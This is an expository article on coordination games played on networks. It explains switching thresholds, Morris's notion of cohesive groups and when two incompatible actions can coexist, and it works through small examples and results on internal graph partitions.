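# Cohesive sets in network games: stability, contagion and communities

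## Coordination games on a network and the threshold for switching

In a coordination game, people gain by making the same choice, whichever choice that is. On a network, each person needs to match only the few people they deal with. For example, a group of friends might choose between two messaging apps that cannot exchange messages. If each friend installs one app and uses it with everybody, an app's value to any of them depends on how many of their own friends use it, and hardly at all on its share of the national market. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, give real examples: different age groups dominate different social-networking sites, and some industries rely on Apple computers although most of the world uses Windows.

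Two incompatible choices can survive side by side in a network, and the theory of cohesive sets explains when. A group is cohesive when every member has a large enough share of their contacts inside it. Such a group can keep its own choice next to people who use the other one if no single member would gain by switching. The share required depends on the payoffs through a single number, the switching threshold. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) presents both the threshold and the idea of cohesion in this form, and most later work builds on it.

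### Players, links and payoffs

A network is a set of players with links between some pairs of them. Two players who share a link are neighbours, and a player's degree is their number of neighbours. Links run both ways. Every player picks one of two actions, 0 or 1, and must use it with all neighbours. Without this restriction, each pair of neighbours could coordinate separately, and there would be little to study. A configuration specifies which action each player uses.

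On every link the two neighbours play a small game, and a player's payoff is the sum of what they earn on all their links. Write u01 for the payoff from using action 0 against a neighbour who uses action 1, and so on for the other three combinations:

| | Neighbour uses 0 | Neighbour uses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses 0** | u00 | u01 |
| **Player uses 1** | u10 | u11 |

The game is a coordination game if u00 is larger than u10 and u11 is larger than u01, so that matching a neighbour gives a higher payoff than not matching, whichever action the neighbour takes.

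A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the neighbours do. In a Nash equilibrium every player's action is a best response to everyone else's, and the equilibrium is pure if nobody picks an action at random. A stable configuration is a pure Nash equilibrium, so no player can earn strictly more by switching alone. Consensus, where everyone takes the same action, is always stable because a player who switched alone would match nobody. Coexistence is a stable configuration in which both actions are used, and whether a network has one depends on its links and the payoffs.

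### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a share x of a player's neighbours use action 1 and the remaining share, 1 − x, use action 0. Per neighbour, action 1 earns x·u11 + (1 − x)·u10 on average, and action 0 earns x·u01 + (1 − x)·u00. Action 1 is therefore a best response exactly when

x·(u11 − u01) ≥ (1 − x)·(u00 − u10).

The left side is what the player gains by matching the neighbours on action 1, and the right side is what they give up by failing to match the others. Solving for x gives x ≥ q, where

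q = (u00 − u10) / ((u00 − u10) + (u11 − u01)).

This q is the switching threshold, the smallest share of neighbours using action 1 at which action 1 is a best response. Players' choices depend on the payoffs only through q. As Morris points out, one can therefore replace any payoff table with a simpler one without changing any best response. In the simpler table, a match on 0 gives a payoff of q, a match on 1 gives 1 − q and a mismatch gives 0.

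Suppose a match on action 1 pays 3, a match on action 0 pays 2 and a mismatch pays 0. The threshold is then q = 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. A player with three neighbours needs two of them on action 1 to switch, since with only one, switching would earn 3 and staying would earn 4. A player with two neighbours needs only one. A player with five neighbours, two of them on action 1, is indifferent because either action earns 6. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, consider the same neighbourhood but fix the payoff for a match on the old action at 1. They find that a match on the new action must pay at least 1.5, the same ratio of 3 to 2.

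Small changes in payoff can matter because the number of neighbours playing an action must be whole. If a match on action 1 paid 4 instead of 3, q would fall to 1/3, and a player with three neighbours would be indifferent between the two actions when only one neighbour played action 1.

### When the better outcome is the riskier one

In the first case action 1 looks better in every respect, but in the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, one action can bring a higher payoff while the other is safer. Two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag, or either can hunt hare alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) sets the payoffs at 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone, and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does. With stag as action 1, u11 = 4, u01 = 3, u00 = 3 and u10 = 0, so q = 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. On a network, a hunter should hunt stag only if at least three quarters of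 their neighbours do.

Stag is the payoff-dominant action, because everyone earns more when all play stag than when all play hare. Hare is the risk-dominant action, meaning the best response when half of the neighbours use each action, since stag then earns 2 on average and hare earns 3. Action 1 is risk-dominant when the threshold q is below one half, and action 0 is when q is above it. In the first case, with q = 0.4, action 1 was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

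Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight laboratory experiments on stag hunts and added a new one. They found that neither the risk-dominant action nor the payoff-dominant one was always the majority's choice. The share of people choosing stag rose with 1 − q, the largest probability of a partner hunting hare at which stag is still worthwhile. With Skyrms's payoffs, this probability is a quarter. A later experiment, reported by Jagau (2024) in *To Catch a Stag*, found that payoff dominance and risk dominance each affect choices independently. The theory of networks, however, uses only best responses, and the threshold is all one needs to determine them.

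### Two triangles and a bridge

A network of six players is enough to show most of the effects. Players A, B and C are all neighbours of one another, and so are D, E and F. A seventh link joins C and D, the bridge players. They have degree 3, and the other four players have degree 2.

Let the first triangle use action 1 and the second action 0, with the payoffs of the first case. A, B, E and F match all their neighbours, so they have no reason to switch. C earns 6 from matching two of its three neighbours and would earn 2 by switching to match D. D earns 4 from matching E and F and would earn 3 by switching to match C. No player gains by switching, so the two actions coexist.

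With the stag hunt's payoffs, the same arrangement does not last. If the first triangle hunts stag and the second hunts hare, two of C's three neighbours hunt stag, which is less than the required three quarters. C earns 8 from stag and would earn 9 from hare, so C switches. A and B are then left with one stag-hunting neighbour each, so each earns 4 from stag and would earn 6 from hare. They switch too, and the whole network hunts hare.

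The model must specify what a player does when both actions give the same payoff, because the choice can change the outcome. If the payoff of a match on action 1 in the first case is raised to 4, then q = 1/3, and player D, with one neighbour in three on action 1, earns 4 from either action. Easley and Kleinberg let an indifferent player choose the new action, so D switches and E and F follow. In *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021), an indifferent player keeps the current action, so the two triangles stay as they are. The definition of a stable configuration above matches the second convention.

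### Why switching one at a time comes to an end

Suppose the players start from any configuration and revise their actions one at a time, each switching to a best response whenever that raises their payoff. This process eventually stops. That needs proof, because one player's switch can give a neighbour a reason to switch, which can give the first player a reason to switch back. The proof uses a potential function, which assigns a number to each configuration so that when a single player switches, the number changes by exactly the change in that player's payoff.

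With the payoffs of the first case, the two players on a link always earn the same amount (3, 2 or 0), and the potential is the sum of that amount over all links. When C switches, only the amounts on C's three links can change, and each changes by as much as C's own payoff on that link, so the potential changes by what C gains or loses in total. McAlister (2026), in *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs*, proves this for the game in which every match pays 1, writing the potential as half the sum of all players' payoffs because that sum counts each link twice. More generally, if the game on each link has a potential, the sum of these potentials over all links is a potential for the network game, as *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (2016) sets out.

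The stag hunt needs an extra step, because on a mismatched link the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter nothing. Subtracting 3 from whatever a player earns against a stag hunter makes these payoffs equal without changing how the player's own two actions compare. The payoffs are then 1 for a match on stag, 3 for a match on hare and 0 for a mismatch. Summed over the seven links of the example, the potential is 7 when everyone hunts stag and 21 when everyone hunts hare, although every player is better off when everyone hunts stag. A potential function measures incentives to switch, which need not agree with welfare. In both games the potential is highest when everyone plays the risk-dominant action, which matters once players make random mistakes.

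Every switch that benefits the player who makes it raises the potential, so no configuration can occur twice. A finite network has finitely many configurations (64 for six players), so the process must stop, and it can stop only at a stable configuration, where no single player gains by switching. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, states this result for any finite game with a potential. In the two-triangle network with the first payoffs, the potential lies between 0 and 21 and each improving switch adds at least 1, so there can be at most 21 switches, a much tighter bound than the number of configurations gives.

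The process can stop at a configuration that does not have the highest potential. In that network, consensus on action 1 has a potential of 21, coexistence with the first triangle on action 1 has 15, and consensus on action 0 has 14. At each of these, a switch by any one player lowers the potential. Which one the players reach can depend on who moves first. Suppose only A uses action 1, so the potential is 10. If A revises first, A returns to action 0 and gains 4, and the network reaches consensus on 0. If B revises first, B switches to action 1 and gains 1, then C switches too and gains 4, and the network reaches coexistence.

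If links run only one way, a potential function may not exist. Suppose three players form a ring and each cares only about matching the player before them. A single 1 can then travel round the ring indefinitely, as the next player copies it, the first player drops it, and so on. Each switch strictly benefits the player making it, so a potential function would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Morris accordingly describes symmetry as a substantive assumption, whereas the infinite population in his model is for convenience.

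### Why simultaneous switching can cycle

A switch that benefits a player is guaranteed to raise the potential only if no one else switches at the same time. Suppose again that only A uses action 1, but now all six players respond simultaneously. A's two neighbours use action 0, so A drops action 1. Half of B's neighbours use action 1, which is above the threshold of 0.4, so B adopts it. C has only one neighbour in three on action 1 and doesn't switch, and neither do D, E and F. Now only B uses action 1, and after the next round only A does again. A expected to gain 4 and B expected to gain 1, each assuming that the other wouldn't switch, but the potential is still 10.

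In an example from Morris, players stand along a line, with odd-numbered players using action 1 and even-numbered players using action 0. Each player sees both neighbours using the other action, so whatever the threshold, all players switch and the pattern reverses every round, forever.

Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012) proved in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* that when players on a finite network best-respond simultaneously, play eventually either settles into one configuration or alternates between two, even if players have different thresholds. From then on, each player either keeps one action or changes it every round. The number of rounds needed to reach this pattern grows at most with the square of the number of players.

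Even the two-step cycle depends on all players revising their choices at the same time. In *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, Ramazi, Riehl and Cao found that when players follow threshold rules of this kind, their choices converge on every network and for every distribution of thresholds, whether they revise one at a time or partly in sync. They conclude that if choices keep cycling under such revision, there must be another cause, such as imitation or a mixture of players who want to match their neighbours and players who want to differ from them.

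## Cohesion: when no single player gains by switching

In the two-triangle network, coexistence lasted at a threshold of 0.4 and collapsed at 0.75. The collapse began with C, the one member of the first triangle who has a neighbour outside it. The definition of cohesion turns this observation into a measure. For each member i of a group X, take the share of i's neighbours who also belong to X. The cohesion of X is the smallest of these shares:

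c(X) = minimum over all i in X of (i's neighbours inside X) / (all of i's neighbours).

A group X is p-cohesive if c(X) is at least p, meaning that every member has at least a fraction p of their neighbours in X. The formula for c(X) assumes that every player has at least one neighbour.

In the first triangle, A and B have both of their neighbours inside and C has two out of three, so the triangle's cohesion is 2/3. Adding members can raise or lower cohesion. If D joins the triangle, cohesion drops to 1/3, because only one of D's three neighbours is inside. If E and F join as well, the group is the whole network and its cohesion is 1.

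### Why the least attached member decides

Suppose players stand along an endless line, each with one neighbour on either side, and take 100 consecutive players as the group. Ninety-eight of them have both neighbours inside the group and two have only one, so the average share of neighbours inside is 0.99, but the cohesion, which is the lowest share, is 1/2. Morris gives this example for a group of any length and calls the two end players critical.

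To see why, let the 100 use action 1 and everyone else action 0, with a threshold of 0.6. Each end player has only half of their neighbours on action 1, so both switch. The players next to them are now at the ends, and they switch for the same reason. If everyone revises at once, the group loses two members per round and is gone after 50 rounds. The players in the middle started with more neighbours in the group than they needed, but this didn't stop the players at the ends from switching.

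The same thing happened to the stag hunters in the first triangle. Their three shares average 8/9, well above the threshold of 3/4, but C's share is only 2/3, which is below it.

Large size does not guarantee high cohesion either. On an endless square grid where each player has four neighbours, a square block of a million players has cohesion 1/2, because each corner player has two neighbours outside the block. Morris notes that no finite group on this grid has higher cohesion. The rightmost member of the top row of any finite group has no group members directly above or to the right, so at most two of that player's four neighbours are in the group.

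### Where the idea came from

Sociologists measured the cohesion of groups before game theorists did. Morris refers to *Social Network Analysis*, the 1994 textbook by Wasserman and Faust, which distinguishes four meanings of the word. A group may count as cohesive if its members have more ties with each other than with outsiders, if their ties are mutual, if they can easily reach one another, or if there are many ties among them. Morris uses the first meaning and applies it to each member separately.

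A group can be cohesive in one of these senses and not in another. Three people who are all friends with each other have as many ties among them as possible, but if each also has ten friends elsewhere, the trio's cohesion is only 2/12.

Morris modelled the mathematics on the theory of what people believe about each other's beliefs. A central tool in that theory identifies the situations where someone gives an event at least probability p. Its counterpart on a network identifies the players who have at least a share p of their neighbours in a given group. Earlier work had covered particular thresholds. For example, Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, mention work from the 1970s on games in which players follow the majority.

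Computer scientists who search for such groups usually also require the group to be connected, meaning that a chain of links inside it joins any two members. *Discovering fortress-like cohesive subgraphs* (2021) attributes this version to Morris, but his own definition does not require connectedness. The requirement would be inconvenient for games, because the players who use action 1 in a stable configuration may well be in several separate parts of the network.

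### The equilibrium theorem

The central result is that a configuration is stable exactly when the players using action 1 form a q-cohesive group and the players using action 0 form a (1 − q)-cohesive group. Morris states this for infinite networks, but it also holds for finite ones.

For the proof, let X be the set of players using action 1, and let i be any member of X. By the definition of the threshold, action 1 is a best response for i exactly when the share of i's neighbours who belong to X is at least q. Everyone in X is therefore playing a best response exactly when the smallest such share among X's members is at least q, which means that X is q-cohesive.

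For a player j outside X, action 0 is a best response exactly when at most a share q of j's neighbours use action 1, which means that at least a share 1 − q use action 0. The neighbours using action 0 are those outside X, so everyone outside X is playing a best response exactly when the players outside X form a (1 − q)-cohesive set. The theorem also covers consensus, where one group is empty and the other is the whole network, with cohesion 1.

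The theorem also gives the thresholds at which a particular split can last. If X uses action 1 and the rest of the network, Y, uses action 0, the configuration is stable exactly when

1 − c(Y) ≤ q ≤ c(X).

Each triangle in the running example has cohesion 2/3, so coexistence is stable for every q from 1/3 to 2/3. This range includes the threshold for the first payoffs (0.4) but not the one for the stag hunt (0.75). A check of all 64 configurations shows that no other kind of coexistence is stable in this network at any threshold. For q in this range, the three members of each triangle therefore use the same action in every stable configuration.

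The two actions usually require different amounts of cohesion. In the version by Ye and colleagues, a match on the old action yields a payoff of 1 and a match on the new one yields 1 + α. Users of the new action need a cohesion of 1/(2 + α), and users of the old one need (1 + α)/(2 + α). With α = 0.5, these are 0.4 and 0.6. Making the new action more attractive lowers the first number and raises the second by the same amount.

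A group may therefore be able to keep one action but not the other. For example, suppose two neighbours, P and Q, are next to four players who are all neighbours of one another. P is linked to one of the four and Q to another. The pair has cohesion 1/2 and the four have cohesion 3/4. At q = 0.4, the pair can keep action 1 while the four use action 0. If the actions were reversed at the same q, P and Q would each need 60 per cent of their neighbours on action 0 and would have only half, so they would switch. Jackson and Storms show that, ties aside, reversing everyone's action preserves stability if the threshold also changes from q to 1 − q. Ties count as stable here, so the rule has no exceptions. The reversed configuration in this example is stable at q = 0.6.

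### Cohesive and closed

Jackson and Storms state the theorem in terms of a single group. They call a group q-closed if every player outside it has less than a share q of their neighbours in it. The players using action 1 must then form a group that is both q-cohesive and q-closed. Apart from ties, this is the same condition as before, because an outsider with less than a share q of their neighbours inside the group has more than a share 1 − q outside it.

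The wording is useful because a group can meet one condition but not the other. At q = 0.4, A and B are cohesive enough to keep action 1, since half of each one's neighbours are in the pair. But the pair isn't closed, because two of C's three neighbours belong to it, so C joins. Raising the threshold makes it harder for a group to be cohesive and easier for it to be closed, which is why some configurations are stable only in a middle range of thresholds.

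The phrase "less than" is needed because Jackson and Storms let an indifferent player adopt action 1, so an outsider with exactly a share q of neighbours in the group would join it. Under their rule, the first triangle can keep action 1 for thresholds above 1/3 and up to 2/3. The definition of a stable configuration used here also allows 1/3. Ties can arise only when q is a fraction with some player's degree as its denominator. In the two-triangle network those values are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and the two rules agree at any other threshold.

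A configuration that depends on payoff ties may be stable but fragile. McAlister gives the example of four players in a ring, where two neighbours use one action, the other two use the other, and every match has a payoff of 1. Each player has one neighbour on each action, so both pairs are exactly 1/2-cohesive, and the threshold is also exactly 1/2. Nobody gains or loses by switching alone. But if one player switches, the neighbour who shared that player's action now has both neighbours on the other action and gains by switching too. The equilibrium is not strict, because a strict equilibrium requires that every player would lose by switching.

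### Unions and the peeling algorithm

The union of two p-cohesive groups is always p-cohesive. Each player in the union belongs to at least one of the groups and has at least a share p of their neighbours there, and all of those neighbours are also in the union. The argument works for any number of groups, whether or not they overlap. The intersection of two p-cohesive groups may not be p-cohesive. On the line, players 1 and 2 form a 1/2-cohesive group, as do players 2 and 3, but the intersection contains only player 2, who has no neighbours in it.

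Any group S therefore has a largest p-cohesive subset, the union of all its p-cohesive subsets, although this may be empty. We can find it by deleting any member who has less than a share p of their neighbours among the remaining members, and repeating until nobody falls short. The share must always be out of all the member's neighbours in the network, including those already deleted.

The order of deletion does not affect the result. Let M be the largest p-cohesive subset of S. As long as all of M remains, each member of M has at least a share p of their neighbours among the remaining players, so the procedure never deletes any of them. When it stops, everyone left has a share of at least p, so the remaining players form a p-cohesive subset of S. This subset contains M, and M is the largest such subset, so the two are equal. The work grows only in proportion to the number of players and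 links, because each player leaves at most once and a departure affects only the counts of that player's neighbours.

Starting from A, B, C and D with p = 0.4, the procedure deletes D, who has one neighbour in three inside, and then stops at the first triangle. So a group that isn't cohesive can have a large cohesive core. Starting from the triangle with p = 0.75, it deletes C, then A and B, leaving nobody. These are the same departures as in the stag hunt. If p = q, peeling matches what happens when S starts on action 1, everyone else sticks to action 0, and members of S drop action 1 whenever they gain by doing so. The players who remain can keep action 1 whatever anyone outside does.

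Network analysts use a similar procedure to find k-cores, groups in which every member has at least k neighbours inside. *The Generalized Mean Densest Subgraph Problem* (2021) describes the standard version, which repeatedly removes whoever has the fewest neighbours left. That order would be wrong for cohesion, which depends on the share of a player's neighbours who remain rather than the number. With p = 1/2, a player with ten of forty neighbours left must be removed, but a player with one of two can stay.

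Unlike the largest cohesive group, a minimal one need not be unique. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Privacy Preservation for Critical Connections in Graphs*, look for a minimal p-cohesive group around a given person to decide which of that person's links to obscure with random noise when they release data about the network. Their algorithm adds as many neighbours as the person still needs, does the same for each newcomer, and finally removes anyone the group can spare. The result may depend on which neighbour it adds first. In the two-triangle network with p = 1/2, starting from A and adding B gives a 1/2-cohesive group of two. Adding C instead can lead to the group A, C, D and E, which is also minimal because it would no longer be 1/2-cohesive if any member left. Li and colleagues score each candidate in a way that favours dense groups, which guides the search but does not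 make the answer unique.

### Players who belong to neither group

The theorem divides the whole network into two groups. In practice, a network may contain a q-cohesive group and a separate (1 − q)-cohesive group, with many players who belong to neither. Ye and colleagues observe that a cohesive group can keep its action whatever the others do, and conclude that several such groups make coexistence possible. The conclusion is right but needs another step, because a configuration is stable only if the players outside these groups also cannot gain by switching.

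Morris proves the missing step with a switching process. The q-cohesive group starts on action 1, and everyone else starts on action 0. Players outside the (1 − q)-cohesive group then switch to action 1 whenever at least a share q of their neighbours use it, while the (1 − q)-cohesive group stays on action 0. The set of players using action 1 can only grow, so on a finite network it must eventually stop growing.

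Once players stop switching to action 1, nobody gains by changing action. The original users of action 1 still have at least a share q of their neighbours in their own group. Those who joined later had at least a share q of their neighbours on action 1 when they switched, and none of those neighbours has gone back. Members of the (1 − q)-cohesive group don't gain by leaving action 0, because at least a share 1 − q of their neighbours are in the group. Any other player still on action 0 has less than a share q of neighbours on action 1, or they would have switched. So the two actions can coexist exactly when the network contains two non-empty groups with no members in common, one q-cohesive and the other (1 − q)-cohesive.

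For example, if a seventh player, G, is placed in the middle of the link between the triangles, C and D become neighbours of G instead of each other. Each triangle still has cohesion 2/3. When the first triangle uses action 1 and the second uses action 0, half of G's neighbours use each action, so G chooses action 1 if q is 0.4 and action 0 if q is 0.6. In both cases, no player in either triangle gains by switching.

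On a finite network with two-way links, the remaining players can start with any actions, not just action 0, and revise one at a time in any order. Members of the two cohesive groups never gain by switching, whatever the others do, so only the remaining players move. Each move raises the potential, so the process must eventually stop.

The actions players settle on may depend on the actions they start with. Suppose we replace G with a third triangle, with one member linked to C and another to D. At q = 0.4, this middle triangle can settle on either action. If all three members use action 0, the one next to C has only a third of their neighbours on action 1 and doesn't switch. If all three use action 1, the one next to D has two thirds of their neighbours on action 1 and doesn't switch either. Two cohesive groups therefore guarantee that the players between them can settle, but don't always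 determine which action they settle on.

### When a group moves together

When a configuration is stable in this sense, no player gains by switching alone, but several players may still gain by switching together. *Symbiosis as a systemic catalyst and the impossibility of coalitions* (2026), which studies games where players prefer to differ from their neighbours, calls a configuration a strong equilibrium if no coalition of any size can make a profitable joint move. Coexistence in a coordination game is often not a strong equilibrium.

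In the two triangles with the first payoffs, a match on action 1 pays 3 and a match on action 0 pays 2. The second triangle uses action 0, and D, E and F earn 4 each. If all three switch to action 1 together, D earns 9 and E and F earn 6 each. No smaller group within the triangle can switch so that every member gains. If only D and E switch, E matches D but not F and earns 3, one less than before. If only E and F switch, each of them earns 3. An agreement among three players would therefore end a configuration in which no player can gain alone. Consensus on action 1 is safe from such agreements, because every player already earns the highest possible payoff with every neighbour.

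The threshold q is not enough to determine whether players gain when a group switches together. Suppose everyone hunts hare. With Skyrms's payoffs, each hunter earns 3 per neighbour and would earn 4 if all switched to stag. The simplified payoffs from the potential calculation, where a match on hare yields 3, a match on stag yields 1 and a mismatch yields 0, lead to the same best responses and the same q of 0.75. But with these payoffs, a joint move to stag would lower everyone's payoff by 2 per neighbour. Cohesion does not distinguish between the two games because it concerns only single switches.

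How much this matters depends on whether the players can talk to each other and trust what they hear. Three friends can easily agree to change messaging apps on the same day, but this is much harder for a town of a hundred thousand people, so the single-player condition is more realistic there.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Each player must use the same action with all neighbours. If C could use action 1 with A and B and action 0 with D, C would earn 8 instead of 6 and there would be no conflict at the boundary.

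The network is also fixed, and a small change to it can matter. If C gains a link to E, only half of C's neighbours are in the first triangle, and the highest threshold at which C can keep action 1 falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Links missing from the data cause the same problem when researchers measure cohesion in real networks. Jackson and Storms give this as one reason to look for groups that remain cohesive and closed over a range of thresholds.

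The analysis also assumes that players know their payoffs. Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, drop this assumption and let people learn the value of an opinion from their neighbours' approval or disapproval. They still find that cohesive groups are sufficient for two opposing opinions to persist.

### Weighted links and different thresholds

Links can be weighted when some contacts matter more than others. A player's share inside a group is then the total weight of their links into the group divided by the total weight of all their links. The theorem and its proof stay the same. Ye and colleagues write the condition in this form, with each player's weights scaled to add up to 1.

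Suppose the link between C and D has weight w and every other link has weight 1. Each triangle then has cohesion 2/(2 + w). With w = 1/2, the cohesion is 0.8 and coexistence is stable for q from 0.2 to 0.8, which includes the stag hunt. With w = 2, the cohesion is 1/2 and coexistence is stable only at q = 1/2. If w is larger, the triangles cannot keep different actions at any threshold, even though the same players are still linked. A different split becomes possible instead. With w = 3, C and D can use action 1 while the other four players use action 0, for q from 0.5 to 0.6.

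Players may also have different thresholds, because they value the actions differently. Each player i on action 1 then needs at least a share q_i of their neighbours on action 1, and each player i on action 0 needs at least 1 − q_i on action 0. The proofs about unions, peeling and the players in between still hold when each player's own threshold is used. If the thresholds are only known to lie in some range, Jackson and Storms show that it is enough for a group to be cohesive at the highest threshold and closed at the lowest. No single player then gains by switching, whatever the thresholds within that range. This test can be stricter than necessary. In the two-triangle network, for example, A, B, E and F have all their neighbours on their own side and would not gain by switching at any threshold, so only the thresholds of C and D matter.

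For some activities, the number of friends who participate matters more than their share. Jackson and Storms give the example of someone who wants to learn a card game if at least three friends play it. A requirement of t friends is the same as a personal threshold of t divided by the player's degree. If everyone in the two-triangle network needs two neighbours on action 1, then A needs both neighbours and C needs two out of three. Both requirements are met when everyone in the first triangle plays action 1, and D, with only one neighbour on action 1, doesn't join.

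With three or more actions, the condition compares the number of neighbours on each action instead of setting a fixed share. McAlister shows that when every match has a payoff of 1, a configuration is an equilibrium exactly when no player has more neighbours on some other action than on their own. For example, a player with two neighbours on their own action, two on a second and one on a third has no reason to switch. Only 2/5 of the neighbours share that player's action, which would be too few if the other three all used the same action.

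## Which networks allow both actions to survive, and how hard such configurations are to find

By the equilibrium theorem, a split of the players can last only if one part is q-cohesive and the other is (1 − q)-cohesive, so the two cohesions must add up to at least 1. In some networks, no split meets this condition.

### Complete networks, stars and rings

In a complete network, everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. Suppose k of the n players use action 1. Each of them has n − 1 neighbours, of whom k − 1 also use action 1, so the group has cohesion (k − 1)/(n − 1). By the same count, the players using action 0 have cohesion (n − k − 1)/(n − 1). The sum is

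(k − 1)/(n − 1) + (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) = (n − 2)/(n − 1),

which is below 1 whatever k is. The two actions therefore cannot coexist at any threshold. The reason is that nobody is their own neighbour. A player on action 1 sees k − 1 others using it, while a player on action 0 sees k. If k − 1 are enough for the first player to stay, k are more than enough for the second to switch.

Too few links can also stop the two actions from coexisting. In a star, the outer players' only neighbour is the central player, so they all copy the centre and only consensus is stable.

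A ring of four or more players lies between these cases. Any group short of the whole ring has a member with a neighbour outside it, so its cohesion is at most 1/2. The cohesions of the two parts can therefore add up to 1 only if both are exactly 1/2, so both actions can survive only at q = 1/2. At that threshold, they survive if every run of players on the same action has at least two members. A ring of six has 18 such configurations, but the players at the ends of the runs are indifferent between the actions. The two triangles joined by a bridge have only one more link than this ring, yet they allow coexistence at every threshold from 1/3 to 2/3.

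### Giving everyone half of their neighbours

At q = 1/2, both actions can survive exactly when the players can be divided into two non-empty groups so that everyone has at least half of their neighbours in their own group. Graph theorists call such a split an internal, friendly or satisfactory partition. *Asymptotically Almost Every 2r-regular Graph has an Internal Partition* (Linial and Louis, 2017) lists Morris's cohesive groups as another name for the same problem.

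By contrast, any network can be split into two groups so that everyone has at least half of their neighbours in the other group. The split with the most links between the groups has this property, because if a player had more neighbours in their own group, moving them across would add links between the groups. The same argument fails for internal partitions, because the split with the fewest links between the groups leaves one group empty. In the game, this corresponds to everyone choosing the same action, which maximises the potential function.

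A theorem that Stiebitz proved in 1996 comes very close to what coexistence needs. Suppose a player v has d(v) neighbours and demands at least a(v) neighbours on their own side if they are in the first group, and at least b(v) if they are in the second. If

d(v) ≥ a(v) + b(v) + 1

for every player, some split into two non-empty groups meets all the demands. With four neighbours each and q = 1/2, players demand two in either group, and 2 + 2 + 1 is one too many. The theorem does provide a split in which members of one group have two neighbours on their own side and members of the other have one. In a complete network of five, this is a group of three and a pair.

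Ban and Linial point out in *Internal Partitions of Regular Graphs* (2013) that, at any threshold, every network has a split in which each player is at most one link short of what they need. A player who is one link short, with 100 neighbours and a payoff of 1 per match, might earn 49 and could earn 51 by switching. That gain is small, but the effect on the network can be large. If 101 players form a complete network and split 51 to 50, each member of the smaller group is in this position. Once one of them switches, the others have more reason to follow, and play ends in consensus.

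In networks without short cycles, the spare link is unnecessary. Linial and Louis report Kaneko's result that d(v) ≥ a(v) + b(v) is enough if the network contains no triangles. A triangle-free network in which everyone has an even number of neighbours, and at least two, therefore always allows coexistence at q = 1/2. A theorem by Diwan also covers odd degrees if there are no cycles of length three or four and everyone has at least three neighbours. Triangles hold the two groups of the running example together, but a theorem that allowed triangles would have to cover every network containing them, including complete networks.

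### Networks where everyone has the same degree

A network is r-regular if every player has r neighbours. The complete network of r + 1 players is r-regular and has no internal partition. DeVos asked whether, for each r, every large enough r-regular network has one. Shafique and Dutton settled degrees 3 and 4, and Ban and Linial settled degree 6. *Internal partitions of 5-regular and 8-regular graphs* (Lin and Zeng, 2026) settled degrees 5 and 8. The question remains open for degree 7 and every degree from 9 upwards.

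| Neighbours per player | Networks proved to have an internal partition |
|---|---|
| 3 | All except the complete network of four and the network described below |
| 4 | All except the complete network of five |
| 5 | All with at least 10 million players |
| 6 | All with at least 12 players |
| 8 | All with at least 10 million players |

The second exception at degree 3 has two sets of three players, with each player linked to all three players in the other set. At q = 1/2, each player needs at least two of their three neighbours on their own action. Coexistence would therefore require each action to have at least two users in each set, which is impossible with only three players per set. Unlike the complete network, this one allows coexistence at another threshold. If one player from each set uses action 1, every player has a third of their neighbours on action 1, so the configuration is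 stable at exactly q = 1/3.

Lin and Zeng split the network into two halves with as few links between them as possible, and show that each half contains a group whose members all have at least half of their neighbours inside the group. Suppose one half did not. Peeling would then delete everyone in it, so it would have few links inside and many to the other half. Lin and Zeng prove that the other half would then contain a small group with very many links among its members. Swapping this group for equally many players from the first half would reduce the number of links between the halves, which contradicts the choice of split. Given two cohesive groups with no members in common, Morris's switching process assigns everyone else. Bärnkopf, Nagy and Paulovics had come close for degree 5 in *A note on internal partitions* (2021), where they found two cohesive groups in every network, but the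 groups could share up to about a quarter of the players.

### Random networks

For even degrees, exceptions are rare, though for some of these degrees nobody has shown that their number is finite. Linial and Louis proved that the share of 2r-regular networks with an internal partition approaches 1 as the number of players grows. Stiebitz's spare link is unnecessary if no four players have five or six links among them and everyone demands at least two neighbours in either group. A large random regular network is unlikely to contain four such players.

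The same argument also covers other thresholds. With five neighbours and q = 0.4, a player needs two neighbours on action 1 to keep playing 1, or three on action 0 to keep playing 0. These requirements add up to five, so almost every large 5-regular network allows coexistence at q = 0.4.

Other researchers have studied much denser networks, in which each pair of players is linked with probability 1/2. Ferber, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Friendly bisections of random graphs*, proved Füredi's 1988 conjecture that, with probability approaching 1 as the network grows, the players can be split into equal halves so that all but a vanishing share have at least half of their neighbours on their own side. Minzer, Sah and Sawhney (2023), in *On Perfectly Friendly Bisections of Random Graphs*, proved the same result with no exceptions.

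According to *Bisection width, max-cut and internal partitions of 5-regular graphs* (2025), their split gives every player at least c√n more neighbours on their own side than on the other, for some constant c. A player has about n/2 neighbours, so the share on their own side is guaranteed to exceed one half by only about c/√n. The guaranteed range of thresholds therefore narrows as the network grows. Still, in a complete network the two cohesions miss the required sum by 1/(n − 1), and removing half of the links at random turns that shortfall into a small surplus.

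### Finding coexistence is hard, finding consensus is not

Finding a consensus takes no search, because one can give everyone the same action. Letting players switch one at a time also leads to a stable configuration, but if that configuration is a consensus, it doesn't show whether a stable configuration with both actions exists.

Deciding whether coexistence is possible at q = 1/2 is NP-complete, as Bazgan, Tuza and Vanderpooten proved in *The satisfactory partition problem*. A proposed split is easy to check by counting neighbours, but a method that quickly decided for every network whether a split exists would also solve a large class of other problems with no known fast method. The problem remains NP-complete if the two groups must be equal in size, but there is a fast method for networks in which nobody has more than four neighbours.

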